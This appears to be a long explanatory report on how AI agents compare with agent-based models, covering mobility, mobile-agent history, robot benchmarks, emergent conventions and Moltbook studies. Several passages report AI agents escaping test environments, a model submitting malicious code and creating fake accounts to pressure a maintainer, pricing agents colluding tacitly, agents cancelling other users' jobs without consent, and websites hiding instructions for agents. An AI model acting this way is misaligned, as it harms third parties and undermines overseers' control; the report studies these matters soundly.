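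Such an agent may eventually stop because its password expires, its developer withdraws the model, or somebody switches off the computer. None of these is a reliable way to stop it, particularly if the company pays the bill automatically and the program moves to a new model whenever the old one disappears. A fixed budget is more predictable. At OpenLife's later rate of $15 a day, $600 lasts 40 days. An expiry date would also work, as long as the agent can't change it. That needs checking, because Masumori and colleagues later let their agents set their own wake-up interval.

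## Can each kind of agent move from one place to another?

To stop a forgotten agent, somebody has to find the computer it runs on, which may be far from the systems it affects. The search would be harder still if the agent could move. Whether it can depends on which of four things "moving" means:

- changing position in a simulation, as Schelling's households do, which only changes some numbers in one computer's memory
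- moving to another computer, where a running program stops, travels with its data and carries on
- acting at a distance, where the program stays put and sends requests to other systems
- moving a body, where the program controls a robot, vehicle or drone

Acting at a distance isn't really movement, though people often describe it that way, for example when they say that an agent "went to" a website. Ng's table has a single row for mobility, so its entries for the four kinds of agent answer different questions. With the meanings separated, the comparison looks like this:

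| | Position in a simulation | Another computer | Action at a distance | A body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM agent | Often | No, unless someone moves the whole simulation | No | No |
| AI agent | Only in a simulated world | Rarely, though its owner can copy its files | Yes, through tools | Only if it controls a robot |
| Agentic AI system | Only in a simulated world | Rarely, though its members may run on different computers | Yes, and each member may have different access | Only if a member controls a robot |
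| Social bot | No | The operator can move the program without followers noticing | Yes, through its accounts | No |

### How a mobile agent travelled

In the 1990s, moving programs between computers was a distinct research field. *Future Directions for Mobile-Agent Research* (Kotz, Gray and Rus, 2002) defines a mobile agent as one that chooses when and where it moves, unlike other mobile code, such as the small programs a browser downloads with a web page.

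In *Mobile agent applications* (1999), Milojicic interviewed supporters and critics of mobile agents. One supporter, Dag Johansen of the University of Tromsø, had sent agents of 5 or 6 kilobytes to a store holding terabytes of satellite images. The agents filtered the images there, which greatly reduced network traffic.

Suppose a similar agent is looking for cloudless pictures of a fjord and has finished with the first of three archives. Its move to the second would go roughly like this:

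1. It stops. The agent reaches an instruction to move and pauses. Johansen said that earlier research had taught the field not to force a program to move in the middle of its work.
2. The system packs it. The software that runs the agent turns its code and its state into a string of bytes. The state includes the pictures found so far and the archives still to visit. Some systems also record the exact point the program had reached, while simpler ones restart it from a fixed point with its data intact.
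3. The system sends the bytes to the second archive.
4. The second archive checks them. A digital signature can show who sent the agent, and the archive then decides what the agent may do.
5. The agent resumes. The archive unpacks it and runs it, and the first archive deletes its copy.

The main reason to send an agent to another machine was to reduce network traffic. If an archive holds 1,000 pictures of 10 megabytes each and five are cloudless, downloading all of them to check transfers 10,000 megabytes. Sending the agent transfers about 0.006 megabytes, plus 50 for the five pictures it sends back. But if the archive already lets users search by cloud cover, a short request returns the same five pictures. The agent is worth sending only if the user needs a test that the archive doesn't offer.

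A mobile agent could also work while its owner was disconnected. Johansen's team built a weather alarm agent that a mobile phone sent to a weather server. The phone could then disconnect, and the agent would call when the weather met the user's condition.

### Protecting the host and the agent

A computer that accepts mobile agents runs programs written by strangers. David Kotz told Milojicic that many people saw such agents as just another kind of virus. Signatures help by identifying who sent an agent, but Kotz and colleagues point out that knowing the sender doesn't determine how much access the agent should get.

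Majewski (1995), on a mailing list about the early web, thought this objection would disappear because people were already downloading programs and running them without reading the code. They would need safe ways to run untrusted code whether or not mobile agents caught on. He was largely right about the need. Browsers now routinely run code from unfamiliar websites in a restricted environment that limits the damage it can do.

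However, a restricted environment protects only the host. The agent needs protection too, because a computer can't run a program without being able to read and change it. Suppose an agent visits three airlines with instructions to pay at most $500 for a flight. The first airline could read the limit and quote $499. The second could delete the first one's quote, and the third couldn't easily tell that anything was missing. *Security for Mobile Agents* identifies this as the main added complication, since an agent passes through several machines, some more trustworthy than others.

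One proposed defence was to encrypt the agent's code so that a host could run it without understanding it. According to Kotz and colleagues, in 2002 this worked only for certain classes of polynomials, which are much simpler than a program that books flights.

### Was it worth moving?

Security concerns can't fully explain why mobile agents failed, though they are the reason people give most often. Kotz and colleagues note that many uses would have been inside closed networks, where one organisation controls every computer and every agent. Such an organisation has little reason to fear its own agents. Yet Milojicic found few mobile agent systems in industrial use, which suggests that the agents didn't offer enough benefit even where they were safe.

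Three IBM researchers, Colin Harrison, David Chess and Aaron Kershenbaum, had examined that question in their 1995 report *Mobile Agents: Are They a Good Idea?* and favoured the technology. But Charles Petrie of Stanford, a critic, told Milojicic that their work showed promise only for the real-time control of equipment and remote instruments. That exception makes sense, because a command from the other side of the world may arrive too late to stop a machine.

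Chess had also worked on *Itinerant Agents for Mobile Computing* (1995), which proposed agents that roam from server to server until they finish a task. Petrie quoted a later message in which Chess admitted having trouble finding a reason for agents to visit several computers, "except that it'd be a way cool thing to play with". Johansen's team had also designed for agents that made several stops, but most agents in the applications it built made only one.

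Supporters didn't really dispute that other methods could do the same jobs. Kotz argued that mobile agents could solve many different problems in one uniform way. That is a reasonable argument for a programmer with all those problems, but a programmer with only one could use something simpler. The argument that mobile agents reduce network traffic also got weaker every year as networks became faster.

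The owner of a server had even less reason to take part. Kotz asked why anyone would let a stranger's agent use their computer to work out digits of pi. Researchers at Dartmouth College, where Kotz worked, had invited organisations around the world to run each other's agents, but only five people had agreed to get involved.

Roth (2004), in *Obstacles to the Adoption of Mobile Agents*, wrote that malware was the only widespread form of mobile agent, perhaps because malicious programs don't need the owner's agreement. Other kinds of mobile code did much better, and Vigna (2004), in *Mobile Agents*, argued that they offered similar advantages with far fewer problems. In a software update, for example, the code travels to the user's computer but doesn't control where it goes next.

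### How AI agents act without moving

Most current AI agents use other systems without moving to them. *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* (Tang and Saadé, 2026) describes agents that query databases, start transactions and coordinate work across platforms. An agent needs tools to do this, and usually credentials, such as passwords or keys, which the other systems accept as proof of permission.

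The coding agent from the earlier examples is normally spread over several places. Its language model runs in the provider's data centre, while the program that carries out the model's choices runs on the company's server, where the agent's notes are also kept. The code the agent repairs may be on a hosting service in another country. At each step, the program sends the context to the provider and receives the model's choice. If that choice is to change a file on the hosting service, the file changes there without the model or the program moving.

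This arrangement avoids much of what made mobile agents unattractive to server owners. The hosting service only answers requests of a kind it already accepts from people and ordinary software, so it doesn't have to run a stranger's program or install anything new.

Agents still face risks, though different ones. A dishonest website can't access or edit an agent's state directly, but it can hide instructions in the text that the agent reads. The model's provider can usually read the whole context, much as a host could read a visiting agent. A company may now send trade secrets to a provider thousands of times a day, even if it wouldn't have sent a program containing them to someone else's computer in 1999.

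### Moving a memory and moving a model

If the company replaces the server that runs the coding agent but the model stays with its provider, the company has to copy only the program, the instructions and the notes, and then set up the credentials again. If the company wants to run the model itself, it also needs the weights, which it can get only if the developer has released them (an open-weight model) or the company has some other right to a copy.

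The two jobs differ enormously in size. Instructions and notes of 50,000 words take up about 300 kilobytes, at six bytes a word. Llama 3.3 70B, the open-weight model from the University of Southern California experiment, has about 70 billion weights. On a connection that carries 100 megabits (12.5 megabytes) per second, the times would be:

| What the company copies | Size | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and notes | 0.3 megabytes | 0.02 seconds |
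| Llama 3.3 70B, at two bytes per weight | 140 gigabytes | About 3 hours |
| Llama 3.3 70B, compressed to half a byte per weight | 35 gigabytes | About 47 minutes |

The new computer must also be able to run what it receives. Almost any computer can store the notes and send requests to a provider. But to run the full version of Llama at a useful speed, a computer must hold all 140 gigabytes in fast memory, which usually takes several specialised chips.

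The new computer can download an open-weight model from a public site, though, instead of copying it from the old one. Only the agent's notes exist nowhere else, so moving the agent may take just a small transfer of text and a suitable computer at the other end.

The copied agent may behave differently from the original. For example, it has a note that "this machine" lacks the password for test 140, which may not be true of the new server. After the company copies the files, both agents will repair the same tests every evening unless somebody switches the old one off, and each may undo the other's work.

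None of this makes the coding agent a mobile agent as Kotz and colleagues define the term, because the company decides when and where it goes. An AI agent with permission to run programs on a second computer could in principle copy its files there and start a new run. That would be much closer to the 1990s idea of a mobile agent, although the language model might still be in the same data centre.

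### Agents outside their test environments

Developers test AI agents in environments that are supposed to limit what the agents can affect. By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed that agents got out of such environments and hacked other systems. Reuters mentioned the disclosures in December 2026 when it covered a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned to investigate both companies.

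An agent is outside its test environment as soon as its actions affect something beyond the boundary, even though its model can keep running on the same servers. An agent that breaks into another system does so remotely. It may gain control of a second computer, but the break-in doesn't put the model's weights there.

An AI agent can act on remote systems without moving to them. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The model could contact the project because the institute had run the test with internet access on. The institute reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that no harm resulted.

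Stopping an agent's run or cutting its connection prevents further actions if the agent has only acted at a distance, but if it has started a copy on another computer, the copy keeps running. Even without a copy, a fake account the agent created stays online after the run ends, and so does any malicious code that a project has accepted from it.

### One persona on several platforms

When a social bot seems to spread from one platform to another, its operator has usually opened a second account and connected the same program to it, so the program itself has not moved. The program can then post the same message to both accounts, perhaps shortened where a platform limits length.

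A social bot's persona is easy to copy, since it consists of a name, a picture and a style of writing, or, for a bot with a language model, a page of instructions. Its audience is harder to move, and a bot with 50,000 followers on one platform normally starts with none on another. Mastodon, a network of independently run servers, is a partial exception, because users can transfer their followers to a new account on another server, although their old posts stay on the old server.

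Matching accounts on two platforms don't prove that one operator runs both. A stranger can copy a popular bot's name and picture, and a careful operator can give each account a different persona. Shared wording is somewhat better evidence, especially if the same unusual mistake appears on both platforms within seconds, but people also copy and paste. The operator's program and login records would be more convincing, but a platform rarely has either for accounts on other platforms.

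If one platform closes the earthquake bot's account after the bot starts to promote a cryptocurrency, the same program can continue on three others. The operator can also move the program to a different computer without the bot's followers seeing any change.

### Language models in control of a robot

Physical movement needs a body, and language models can now control one. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested several models on simulated bodies, a robotic arm and a real four-legged robot. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, gave nine models control of a simulated humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, for ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised a task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then tried the task in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting.

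Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of its 100 attempts. The models were better at moving around than at handling objects. All nine earned full marks for finding their way through a warehouse without disturbing the packages, but none got any laundry into the washing machine, and they placed only five dishes in the rack in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher. The models that put a box on a shelf pressed it between the robot's palms without using the fingers.

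The results are limited evidence about mobility. The language models chose where the robot should go, but a separate controller kept it balanced. The robot was also simulated, so nothing physically moved, and the results don't show how it would cope with slippery floors or people stepping out from behind shelves in a real warehouse.

Another test from the same month, Robots' Last Exam, shows more clearly how much difficulty a body adds. Nine models had to complete 16 whole jobs in simulated workplaces such as a café and a laboratory, according to *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot* on the Vietnamese news site Báo Mới. The test comes close to comparing agents that can move with agents that only have moving sensors or effectors (the parts that act on the world), a distinction Burgin and Dodig-Crnkovic proposed in *A Systematic Approach to Artificial Agents* (2009).

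In one version, the models controlled a movable camera and free-floating grippers. Claude Fable 5.2 completed five jobs, Claude Opus 5.5 two and GPT-6.2 Astra one. In the other version, they controlled a simulated robot with two arms and limited joint movement, and no model completed a job. Fable did much better on short tasks with a prepared starting position, completing 46 of 80. In a whole job, an early mistake can make every later step impossible.

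Robots are also an example of the one case in which the IBM researchers saw promise in sending programs to distant machines. A robot that waits for a language model's reply after every small movement spends most of its time standing still, and Laurente-Ticong notes that the simulated humanoid moved for only a small fraction of each session. In a separate experiment with real robotic arms, Robocurve let GPT-6.2 Astra adjust the speed of movements and send several commands at once. This raised the number of successful attempts at standing three bottles upright from five out of ten to all ten, and cut the median time from 16.6 minutes to 4, compared with the same model using the original controls.

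## Do groups of AI agents behave like agent-based models?

Mark Liberman's prediction on Language Log that communities of AI agents will develop cultures rests on a comparison with agent-based models. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

- Simple agents that interact and change one another's state can produce norms that nobody designed, as decades of agent-based models have shown.
- AI agents also interact, and they change state when they do.
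- Communities of AI agents will therefore develop cultures, which people may neither expect nor want.

The agents don't have to be intelligent. Some readers objected that language models can't really reason or learn. In a follow-up, Language Log's *What makes an AI system an agent?*, Liberman replied that this might be true but didn't affect the argument. He is right, because Schelling's simulated households produce segregation without understanding it. Showing that AI agents don't understand what they are doing therefore wouldn't rule out a culture among them.

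But Liberman also called the result inevitable, which doesn't follow. *Agent-Based Models*, a 2014 review by De Marchi and Page that Liberman recommends, lists randomness as a possible outcome of such models, along with stable states, cycles and complex patterns. If Schelling's households didn't care who lived next to them, none would move and the random starting arrangement wouldn't change. Patterns appear only under some rules, and nobody can read a language model's rule in advance. So the argument shows that AI agents could develop cultures, but we need evidence to tell when they do.

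Researchers also have to distinguish agents that influence each other from agents that are merely similar. A thousand agents that run on one model may all write in the same style because of their shared training, even if they have never interacted. Liberman's argument is about habits that arise from the agents' interactions.

### Sellers that learned high prices

In a pricing experiment, Emilio Calvano and colleagues made Q-learning programs compete as sellers in a simulated market (*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing and Collusion*, 2019, quoted by Liberman in Language Log's *More on algorithmic culture*). Each program kept an estimate of what every action would earn, like the sugar-gathering agent described earlier.

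The sellers consistently learned to charge more than they would in a competitive market, without communicating with each other. They kept prices high by punishing any seller that cut its price. The other sellers charged low prices for a limited time, then gradually returned to high ones.

Suppose two pricing programs each charge $10 and earn $100 a day. One cuts its price to $8 and earns $130 that day, but the other then cuts its price too, and both earn $70 on each of the next three days. Over the four days, the first program earns $340 instead of $400. After this happens a few times, it estimates that cutting the price will earn less than leaving it alone, so both programs can keep their prices at $10 without any concept of an agreement.

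The result held when the sellers had different costs or faced different demand, and when the number of sellers changed. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues (2024) proved that two sellers can reach prices close to a monopoly's even if their programs contain no threats of punishment. A regulator who searched pricing programs for threats could therefore miss the problem.

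Calvano's sellers acted only on a simulated market, so they were ABM agents. Their behaviour supports Liberman's first premise, but it can't show what language models would do. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) cite more direct evidence from experiments in which competing language-model agents colluded tacitly and divided up markets without being instructed to.

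### How 24 agents settled on a letter

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) took the naming game, an agent-based model of how a group comes to use the same word for something, and replaced its simple agents with language models. They then checked whether the group still behaved as the naming game predicts.

In the main version, 24 agents chose names from a set of ten letters. At each step, the program paired two agents at random and each picked a letter. If the letters matched, both agents gained 100 points, and if not, both lost 50. Each agent saw its last five rounds in its prompt, with both players' choices and the points, but wasn't told that a wider group existed. The agents therefore had a reason to match their partner, but nobody had asked them to make the whole group agree.

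The groups agreed anyway. With three of the four language models, all the agents were using the same letter by about the fifteenth round. Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups choosing from 26 letters. The rate of successful matches rose much as it does in the original naming game.

In the naming game, every letter has the same chance of winning, but the groups of language models settled on some letters more often than others. Some of this bias came from individual preference. When the whole alphabet was available, agents overwhelmingly started with A, and so the group settled on A. But groups also came to favour certain letters when individual agents had no preference.

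The researchers traced one case with Llama 3.1 and only two letters, Q and M. Agents chose M 50.8% of the time in the first round and 48.7% in the second, neither significantly different from half. By the third round the figure was 56.3%, a bias that a developer who tested only the model's first choice would have missed. The agents were reacting unequally to mirror-image histories. After failing to match twice, agents that had played M and then Q went back to M 84.8% of the time, while those that had played Q and then M went back to Q only 45.1% of the time.

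This is good evidence that language-model agents can produce a convention nobody designed. It is a very thin culture, though. Lee and colleagues argue that no true society of AI agents exists yet, because a society needs four things:

- members with objectives of their own, which they can pursue even against the group
- shared rules, with consequences for breaking them
- members that make their own decisions
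- a large population whose interactions continue over time

They find the naming experiment too small and its agents too alike. A team of coding agents also fails their test, since its members serve a single goal. The list helps us decide what to call a society, but not where to expect emergence, because Schelling's households produce a pattern without reasoning for themselves.

AI agents may also form conventions more easily than full norms, which include a shared view of what people ought to do. In the experiments in *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026), language-model agents made contributions in repeated rounds, and researchers privately asked them what they expected. The agents' behaviour and expectations converged, but the agents agreed less about what ought to happen than about what was happening.

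### One agent for everybody, or one each

A group can also produce a result that none of its members' users wanted. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that work for different people but share a resource. They wrote 77 scenarios in four settings:

- researchers' agents share a budget for running AI jobs overnight
- programmers' agents share the machines that test code before a release
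- patients' agents book urgent appointments at a clinic that is already full
- personal assistants arrange a group meal, booking or trip

In each scenario, they compared a team, in which every user had a separate agent, with a coordinator, a single agent that served all the users. They normally ran each arrangement 20 times. These are the results for two Claude models when the team's agents could send each other messages:

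| Setting | Measure | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: team | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI jobs | Value completed, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Code release | Value released, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

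In the fourth setting, one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the team did.

The teams failed in several ways. In the jobs setting, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average, while Opus 5 agents never did.

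Some of the failures occurred because agents acted before reading their messages. In the personal assistant setting, the agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the special request, but the message had reached its context in only 47–67% of runs. When the researchers blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 teams succeeded in 73.1% of the runs they had previously failed, compared with 45.5% when those cases were rerun without this change.

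More communication didn't always help either. At the clinic, Opus 5 teams did better without direct messages (81.0%) than with them (69.5%), although teams without direct messages could still read shared patient notes.

*Worse Together* supports the general idea behind Liberman's argument, because the same model did well as a single coordinator for all the users and badly as a team of agents serving them separately. Nobody could have predicted the team's result from the coordinator's. But the coordinator has every request in one context, so part of its advantage is better information. The experiment also contains no culture, since each run started afresh and practices could not pass between runs. The outcome also depended heavily on instructions, and adding three raised the Opus 5 clinic teams to 95.3%, above the coordinator.

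Agents built on the same model can also interfere with each other by making the same choice. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents each chose between two services or waited. The researchers gave the agents either one shared random number or a different number each. With two of the models, the agents picked each service at nearly the same rate in both cases, but the groups completed very different amounts of work.

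Suppose each of the nine agents requests a service whenever its number falls in the lowest third. About three agents request it at a time if their numbers are separate, but if they share a number, either all nine request it or none does, even though each agent still requests it a third of the time. Builders of agent-based models usually give every agent its own random draws, so their simulations can miss this crowding.

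### What happened on Moltbook

The discussion site Moltbook gave researchers a much larger group of agents to study, outside the laboratory. They post, comment and vote there while their owners watch. Matt Schlicht, the head of an AI shopping company, had an AI write the code over a weekend, and the site opened in late January 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta Platforms to acquire AI social network Moltbook for Agentic AI chops*, one group of agents posted about starting a religion, and a separate thread called for a purge of humanity. Meta agreed to buy the site in March.

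Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested whether these agents changed one another. They used 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments from the site's first twelve days. A program turned each post into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that posts with similar meanings got similar numbers. The researchers then measured three things:

- **Drift:** how far an agent's later posts had moved from its earlier ones. The most active agents moved least. There was no common direction, and agents were as likely to move away from the site's average as towards it.
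- **Feedback:** whether an agent's next ten posts were closer to its popular posts than to its unpopular ones.
- **Contact:** whether an agent's posts came to resemble a post it had commented on. They compared the 20 posts before the comment with the 20 after it.

The feedback measure works like this. Within each set of ten posts, the researchers took the 30% with the most votes and the 30% with the fewest. They then calculated:

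net progress = change in distance from the unpopular posts − change in distance from the popular posts

If an agent's average distance from its popular posts falls from 0.30 to 0.25, while its distance from the unpopular ones rises from 0.30 to 0.33, its net progress is 0.03 − (−0.05) = 0.08. The positive value means the agent has moved towards what its readers liked. On Moltbook, net progress values clustered around zero and looked the same when the researchers shuffled the votes at random. The contact measure was also near zero.

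Li, Li and Zhou also published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential accounts or notable posts. Only 15 received comments, and only one received valid recommendations. The researchers conclude that a large population and constant interaction aren't enough to socialise agents.

That conclusion is fair for the site's first days, but post scores may have varied too little for the feedback test to be informative. In a larger archive of Moltbook, the median post had a score of zero. If most of an agent's ten posts have the same score, the split between "popular" and "unpopular" posts is nearly arbitrary, and even an agent that responded to votes would show no progress.

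In *What Do AI Agents Talk About?*, Dube, Zhu and colleagues (2026) suggest why the agents might not adapt. They examined OpenClaw, the program that runs most Moltbook agents, and counted the tokens (words or parts of words) in an agent's context before it writes. One typical agent had about 25,300 tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and personal files, so a 200-token post made up less than 1% of the total. The agent also saved nothing from the posts it read unless it chose to.

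The share of the context is a poor measure of influence, because a short question at the end of a long prompt can determine the whole answer. The point about memory is stronger, because Liberman's second premise requires that interactions change an agent's state, and nothing from most interactions on Moltbook carried over to the next session. In the naming experiment, by contrast, every prompt included what recent partners had chosen, and agents scored points for matching their partners.

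Dube and colleagues also found that Moltbook sends agents instructions to upvote generously and to put engagement ahead of writing new posts. If thousands of agents leave friendly comments, they may be following these instructions rather than a custom that arose among them.

### Evidence of norms, and another explanation

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, analysed a month of data on 148,000 agents and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They report that agents responded strongly to upvotes and followed the norms of their communities. For each agent, they calculated the share of its posts that came after its most upvoted one. They treated a share above one half as a sign that the reward had made the agent more active.

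The measure can't show that. Suppose an agent posts once a day for ten days and its second post gets the most votes. Eight of its ten posts come after that one, a share of 0.8, even though its posting rate never changed. Comparing posts per day before and after the popular post would be more convincing.

The study's evidence on norms is better but still ambiguous. In 130 of 189 communities, at least one recurring type of post was a clear norm, as judged by a language model. But 57.2% of all posts in the data belonged to a token-trading scheme with a fixed format, which an agent can follow without learning anything from its neighbours. In communities devoted to other subjects, 305 of the 886 posts that discussed this spam were complaints. The agents may have been enforcing a norm, or the models may have learned from human writing that people dislike spam.

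*Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) suggests how communities could become distinct even if no agent changes. The study followed 42 communities in a 100-day archive. A measure of the difference between the communities' vocabularies rose from 0.39 to 0.52, but long-standing members didn't grow more alike. Newcomers already resembled the community they joined, and agents that fitted in stayed active longer.

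This closely resembles Schelling's model, in which households never change their group or their threshold, and neighbourhoods become distinct because of who moves in and who leaves. If Li, Han and colleagues are right, Moltbook did behave like an agent-based model, but one of sorting rather than learning. Liberman's argument would then hold in a weaker form, since the communities would have developed characters that no agent planned.

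However, their evidence on newcomers is weak. They compared each newcomer's first post with the community it had joined and with a randomly chosen community. A first post about a cryptocurrency will be closer to the cryptocurrency community, whatever the agent's style. The pattern also wasn't universal. Of the 42 communities, 12 became significantly more uniform over time, while 8 became significantly less so.

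### How much of it was human?

Li, Li and Zhou assumed that no people took part in the conversations. Ning Li (2026) uses the timing of posts to dispute this in *The Moltbook Illusion*. OpenClaw wakes an agent on a regular schedule, so an agent left to itself should post at fairly even intervals. If its owner tells it to post immediately, the intervals become less even.

The measure is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the intervals divided by their average. Intervals of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours have an average of 4 and a standard deviation of about 0.7, so the coefficient is 0.18. Intervals of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours also average 4, but their standard deviation is about 5.2, so the coefficient is 1.3. Ning Li classified accounts with values below 0.5 as autonomous and those with values above 1 as human-influenced. Among 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3%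 were autonomous by this standard, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest fell in between.

None of the six most famous episodes, including the religion, began with a clearly autonomous account. Four accounts produced 32% of all comments. Ning Li also cites others' findings that cast doubt on the site's numbers. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts ran the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed, and the news site 404 Media found that a security flaw let people post as any agent.

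Uneven timing doesn't prove that a person intervened, though. An agent that wakes every four hours and has a 50% chance of posting each time will have a coefficient of variation of about 0.71 (the square root of 1 − 0.5), which puts it in the uncertain group without any human help. The site also shut down for 44 hours during the study, and if the calculation includes that gap, even a perfectly regular agent could have a coefficient above 1.

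Ning Li checked the method against this shutdown. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours afterwards, 87.7% had irregular timing, which fits the idea that people were closely involved with them. But every agent needed its owner to reconnect it, so an early return shows that the owner was paying attention but not whether the owner or the agent chose the words.

The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but human involvement was clearly substantial. It could also distort the results of the other studies. An agent may look resistant to influence because its owner keeps prompting it on one subject, or look as if it has learned because its owner copies whatever gets upvotes.

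### One language model in Schelling's grid

In *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models*, Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues (2026) added a language model to Schelling's model. One agent used the language model to classify its neighbours, and the others used the ordinary rule. The grid had 20 by 20 cells, about 80% of them occupied, and the agents wanted at least 70% of their neighbours to be similar.

The neighbours described themselves to this agent in words, with one group saying "Sky is beautiful" and the other "Fire is beautiful". The language model had instructions to like either blue or red, and it had to call one tool for each similar neighbour and another for each different one. The ordinary program then worked out whether the agent was happy and moved it if necessary.

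Blando and colleagues first tested four sizes of the Qwen3.5 model. The smallest, with 0.8 billion weights, often misclassified neighbours or made the wrong number of tool calls. The 2-billion-weight model got stuck when it had to classify three neighbours at once. The 4-billion and 9-billion-weight models made no mistakes. Modellers therefore need to test the model they choose, but the failures don't show that language models in general can't do the task, because all four models are small by current standards.

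They then ran the simulation 20 times with the 4-billion-parameter model and 20 times without it. In both versions, the share of happy agents rose from about 0.65 to nearly 1 within 60 steps, with no significant difference between them. Using the model raised the running time from about 2 seconds to 8,917 seconds, or roughly two and a half hours.

This doesn't show that language models leave Schelling's result unchanged. With about 320 agents on the grid, one agent can directly change the share of happy agents by only about 0.003, far less than the experiment could detect, since its margins of error spanned up to 0.1. The language model could also hardly behave differently from the ordinary rule, because it only had to make the same count and the researchers had picked a model that counted correctly.

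A population made up only of language-model agents could behave differently. An agent that miscounts one neighbour may move when it should have stayed, which changes the count for the agents around it. The effect of one agent's occasional mistake would soon fade in a population of 320, but frequent mistakes by all of them might prevent the neighbourhoods from settling. Agents that could decide for themselves whether to move might also stay for reasons that Schelling never included, such as the cost of moving. To find out, researchers would have to gradually increase the number of language-model agents and let them make more of the decision themselves.

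### Can language models stand in for people?

Whether AI agents resemble people matters a great deal to a social scientist who wants to put them into an agent-based model of a human population, and the evidence so far is discouraging. The resemblance doesn't matter for predicting how AI agents themselves will behave.

Ashery and colleagues tested how easily a group gives up a convention. After all the agents had settled on one of two letters, the researchers added agents that always used the other. Controlled experiments with people suggest that a committed minority of about 25% can change the whole group's convention. With language models, the necessary share ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter, and groups running on Llama 3.1 abandoned their weaker letter without any committed minority. The share for people is also uncertain, with real-life estimates ranging from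 0.3% to 40%. Still, a government can't use a simulation to work out how many people it has to persuade when the tipping point depends so much on the choice of model.

Language models may also drift from the people they are supposed to represent. Feng and colleagues compared what Moltbook agents wrote with the interests in their profiles. They set a similarity threshold that 5% of randomly matched profiles and texts would pass. Only 5.83% of the agents' posts passed, barely more than chance, while 11.03% of their comments did. The average similarity also fell over an agent's first week. Moltbook's agents weren't trying to imitate particular people, but a modeller who prompts an agent to act as a retired farmer should check that it still sounds like one after a hundred messages.

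Lee and colleagues cite a simulation with 10,000 language-model agents that reproduced political polarisation. As with Epstein's evolved rules, however, matching the overall pattern doesn't show that the agents became polarised for the reasons people do.

Detailed agents are also expensive. In Blando and colleagues' simulation, each use of the language model took about 7.3 seconds. If every agent made one such decision per step and the computer handled them one at a time, 60 steps would take this long:

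| Agents | Decisions in one run | Time for one run | Time for 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1,500 | 3 hours | 2.5 days |
| 320 | 19,200 | 39 hours | 32 days |
| 10,000 | 600,000 | 51 days | 2.8 years |

Faster hardware and parallel processing would greatly shorten these times, but the number of decisions would stay the same. A modeller with a fixed budget would still have to choose between more agents, more steps, longer prompts and more runs. Cutting the number of runs is risky because a single run can't show whether its result was typical.

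Modellers can avoid some of this computing by using a language model only for tasks that depend on language. In Ng and Carley's simulated song contest, the language model wrote the posts while an ordinary rule decided who interacted with whom. The migration model of Burkina Faso used a model trained on survey answers, which takes much less computing to run. That may be enough detail for a question about where people move. A study of how a rumour changes as people retell it requires agents that can write, even if that limits the simulation to a village instead of a country.

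## Are these four properties enough to judge risk?

A Sugarscape agent has nearly all the properties compared in this report. In the fuller versions of the model, it trades with its neighbours, picks up their cultural traits, ages, dies and moves around the grid. But its actions affect only the simulation, where the most harm it can do is leave another agent without sugar.

An AI agent that makes one large payment sends a single instruction to a bank, learns nothing, runs for a few seconds and stays on one computer. But if the money goes to the wrong account, a company may be unable to pay its staff.

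The four properties therefore aren't enough to rank agents by how dangerous they are. An overseer also has to find out what an agent can affect, how much, and whether anyone could undo the effects.

### A transfer of 52 million tokens

Something similar to the payment case happened in February 2026. *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, by Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee who writes as pashpashpash, describes an OpenClaw agent that Pash had run for weeks without letting it handle money or talk to anyone else. Pash considered it harmless, then gave it a cryptocurrency wallet with $50,000, a Twitter account and trading tools. Strangers created a token in the agent's name and sent it 5% of the supply, about 52 million tokens.

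The agent got into the habit of giving small sums to people who begged for them online. One asked for about $320, supposedly to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent bought roughly $300 worth of the token for him, but sent everything in the wallet, worth about $450,000. The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, puts the value at $441,000 and notes that nobody could reverse the transfer. Both figures are based on market prices, and the recipient would probably have pushed the price down by selling so many tokens at once.

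The OECD entry attributes the mistake to a misread request, but Pash gives a more specific cause. The agent's session had crashed, and Pash started a new one. The agent recovered its habit of giving from old transcripts, but not its wallet balance, which it had never written to a file. It checked the wallet only after buying tokens, and assumed it had just bought all 52 million tokens it found there. The mistake thus happened because of a gap in memory, and was so expensive because the agent had access to the wallet.

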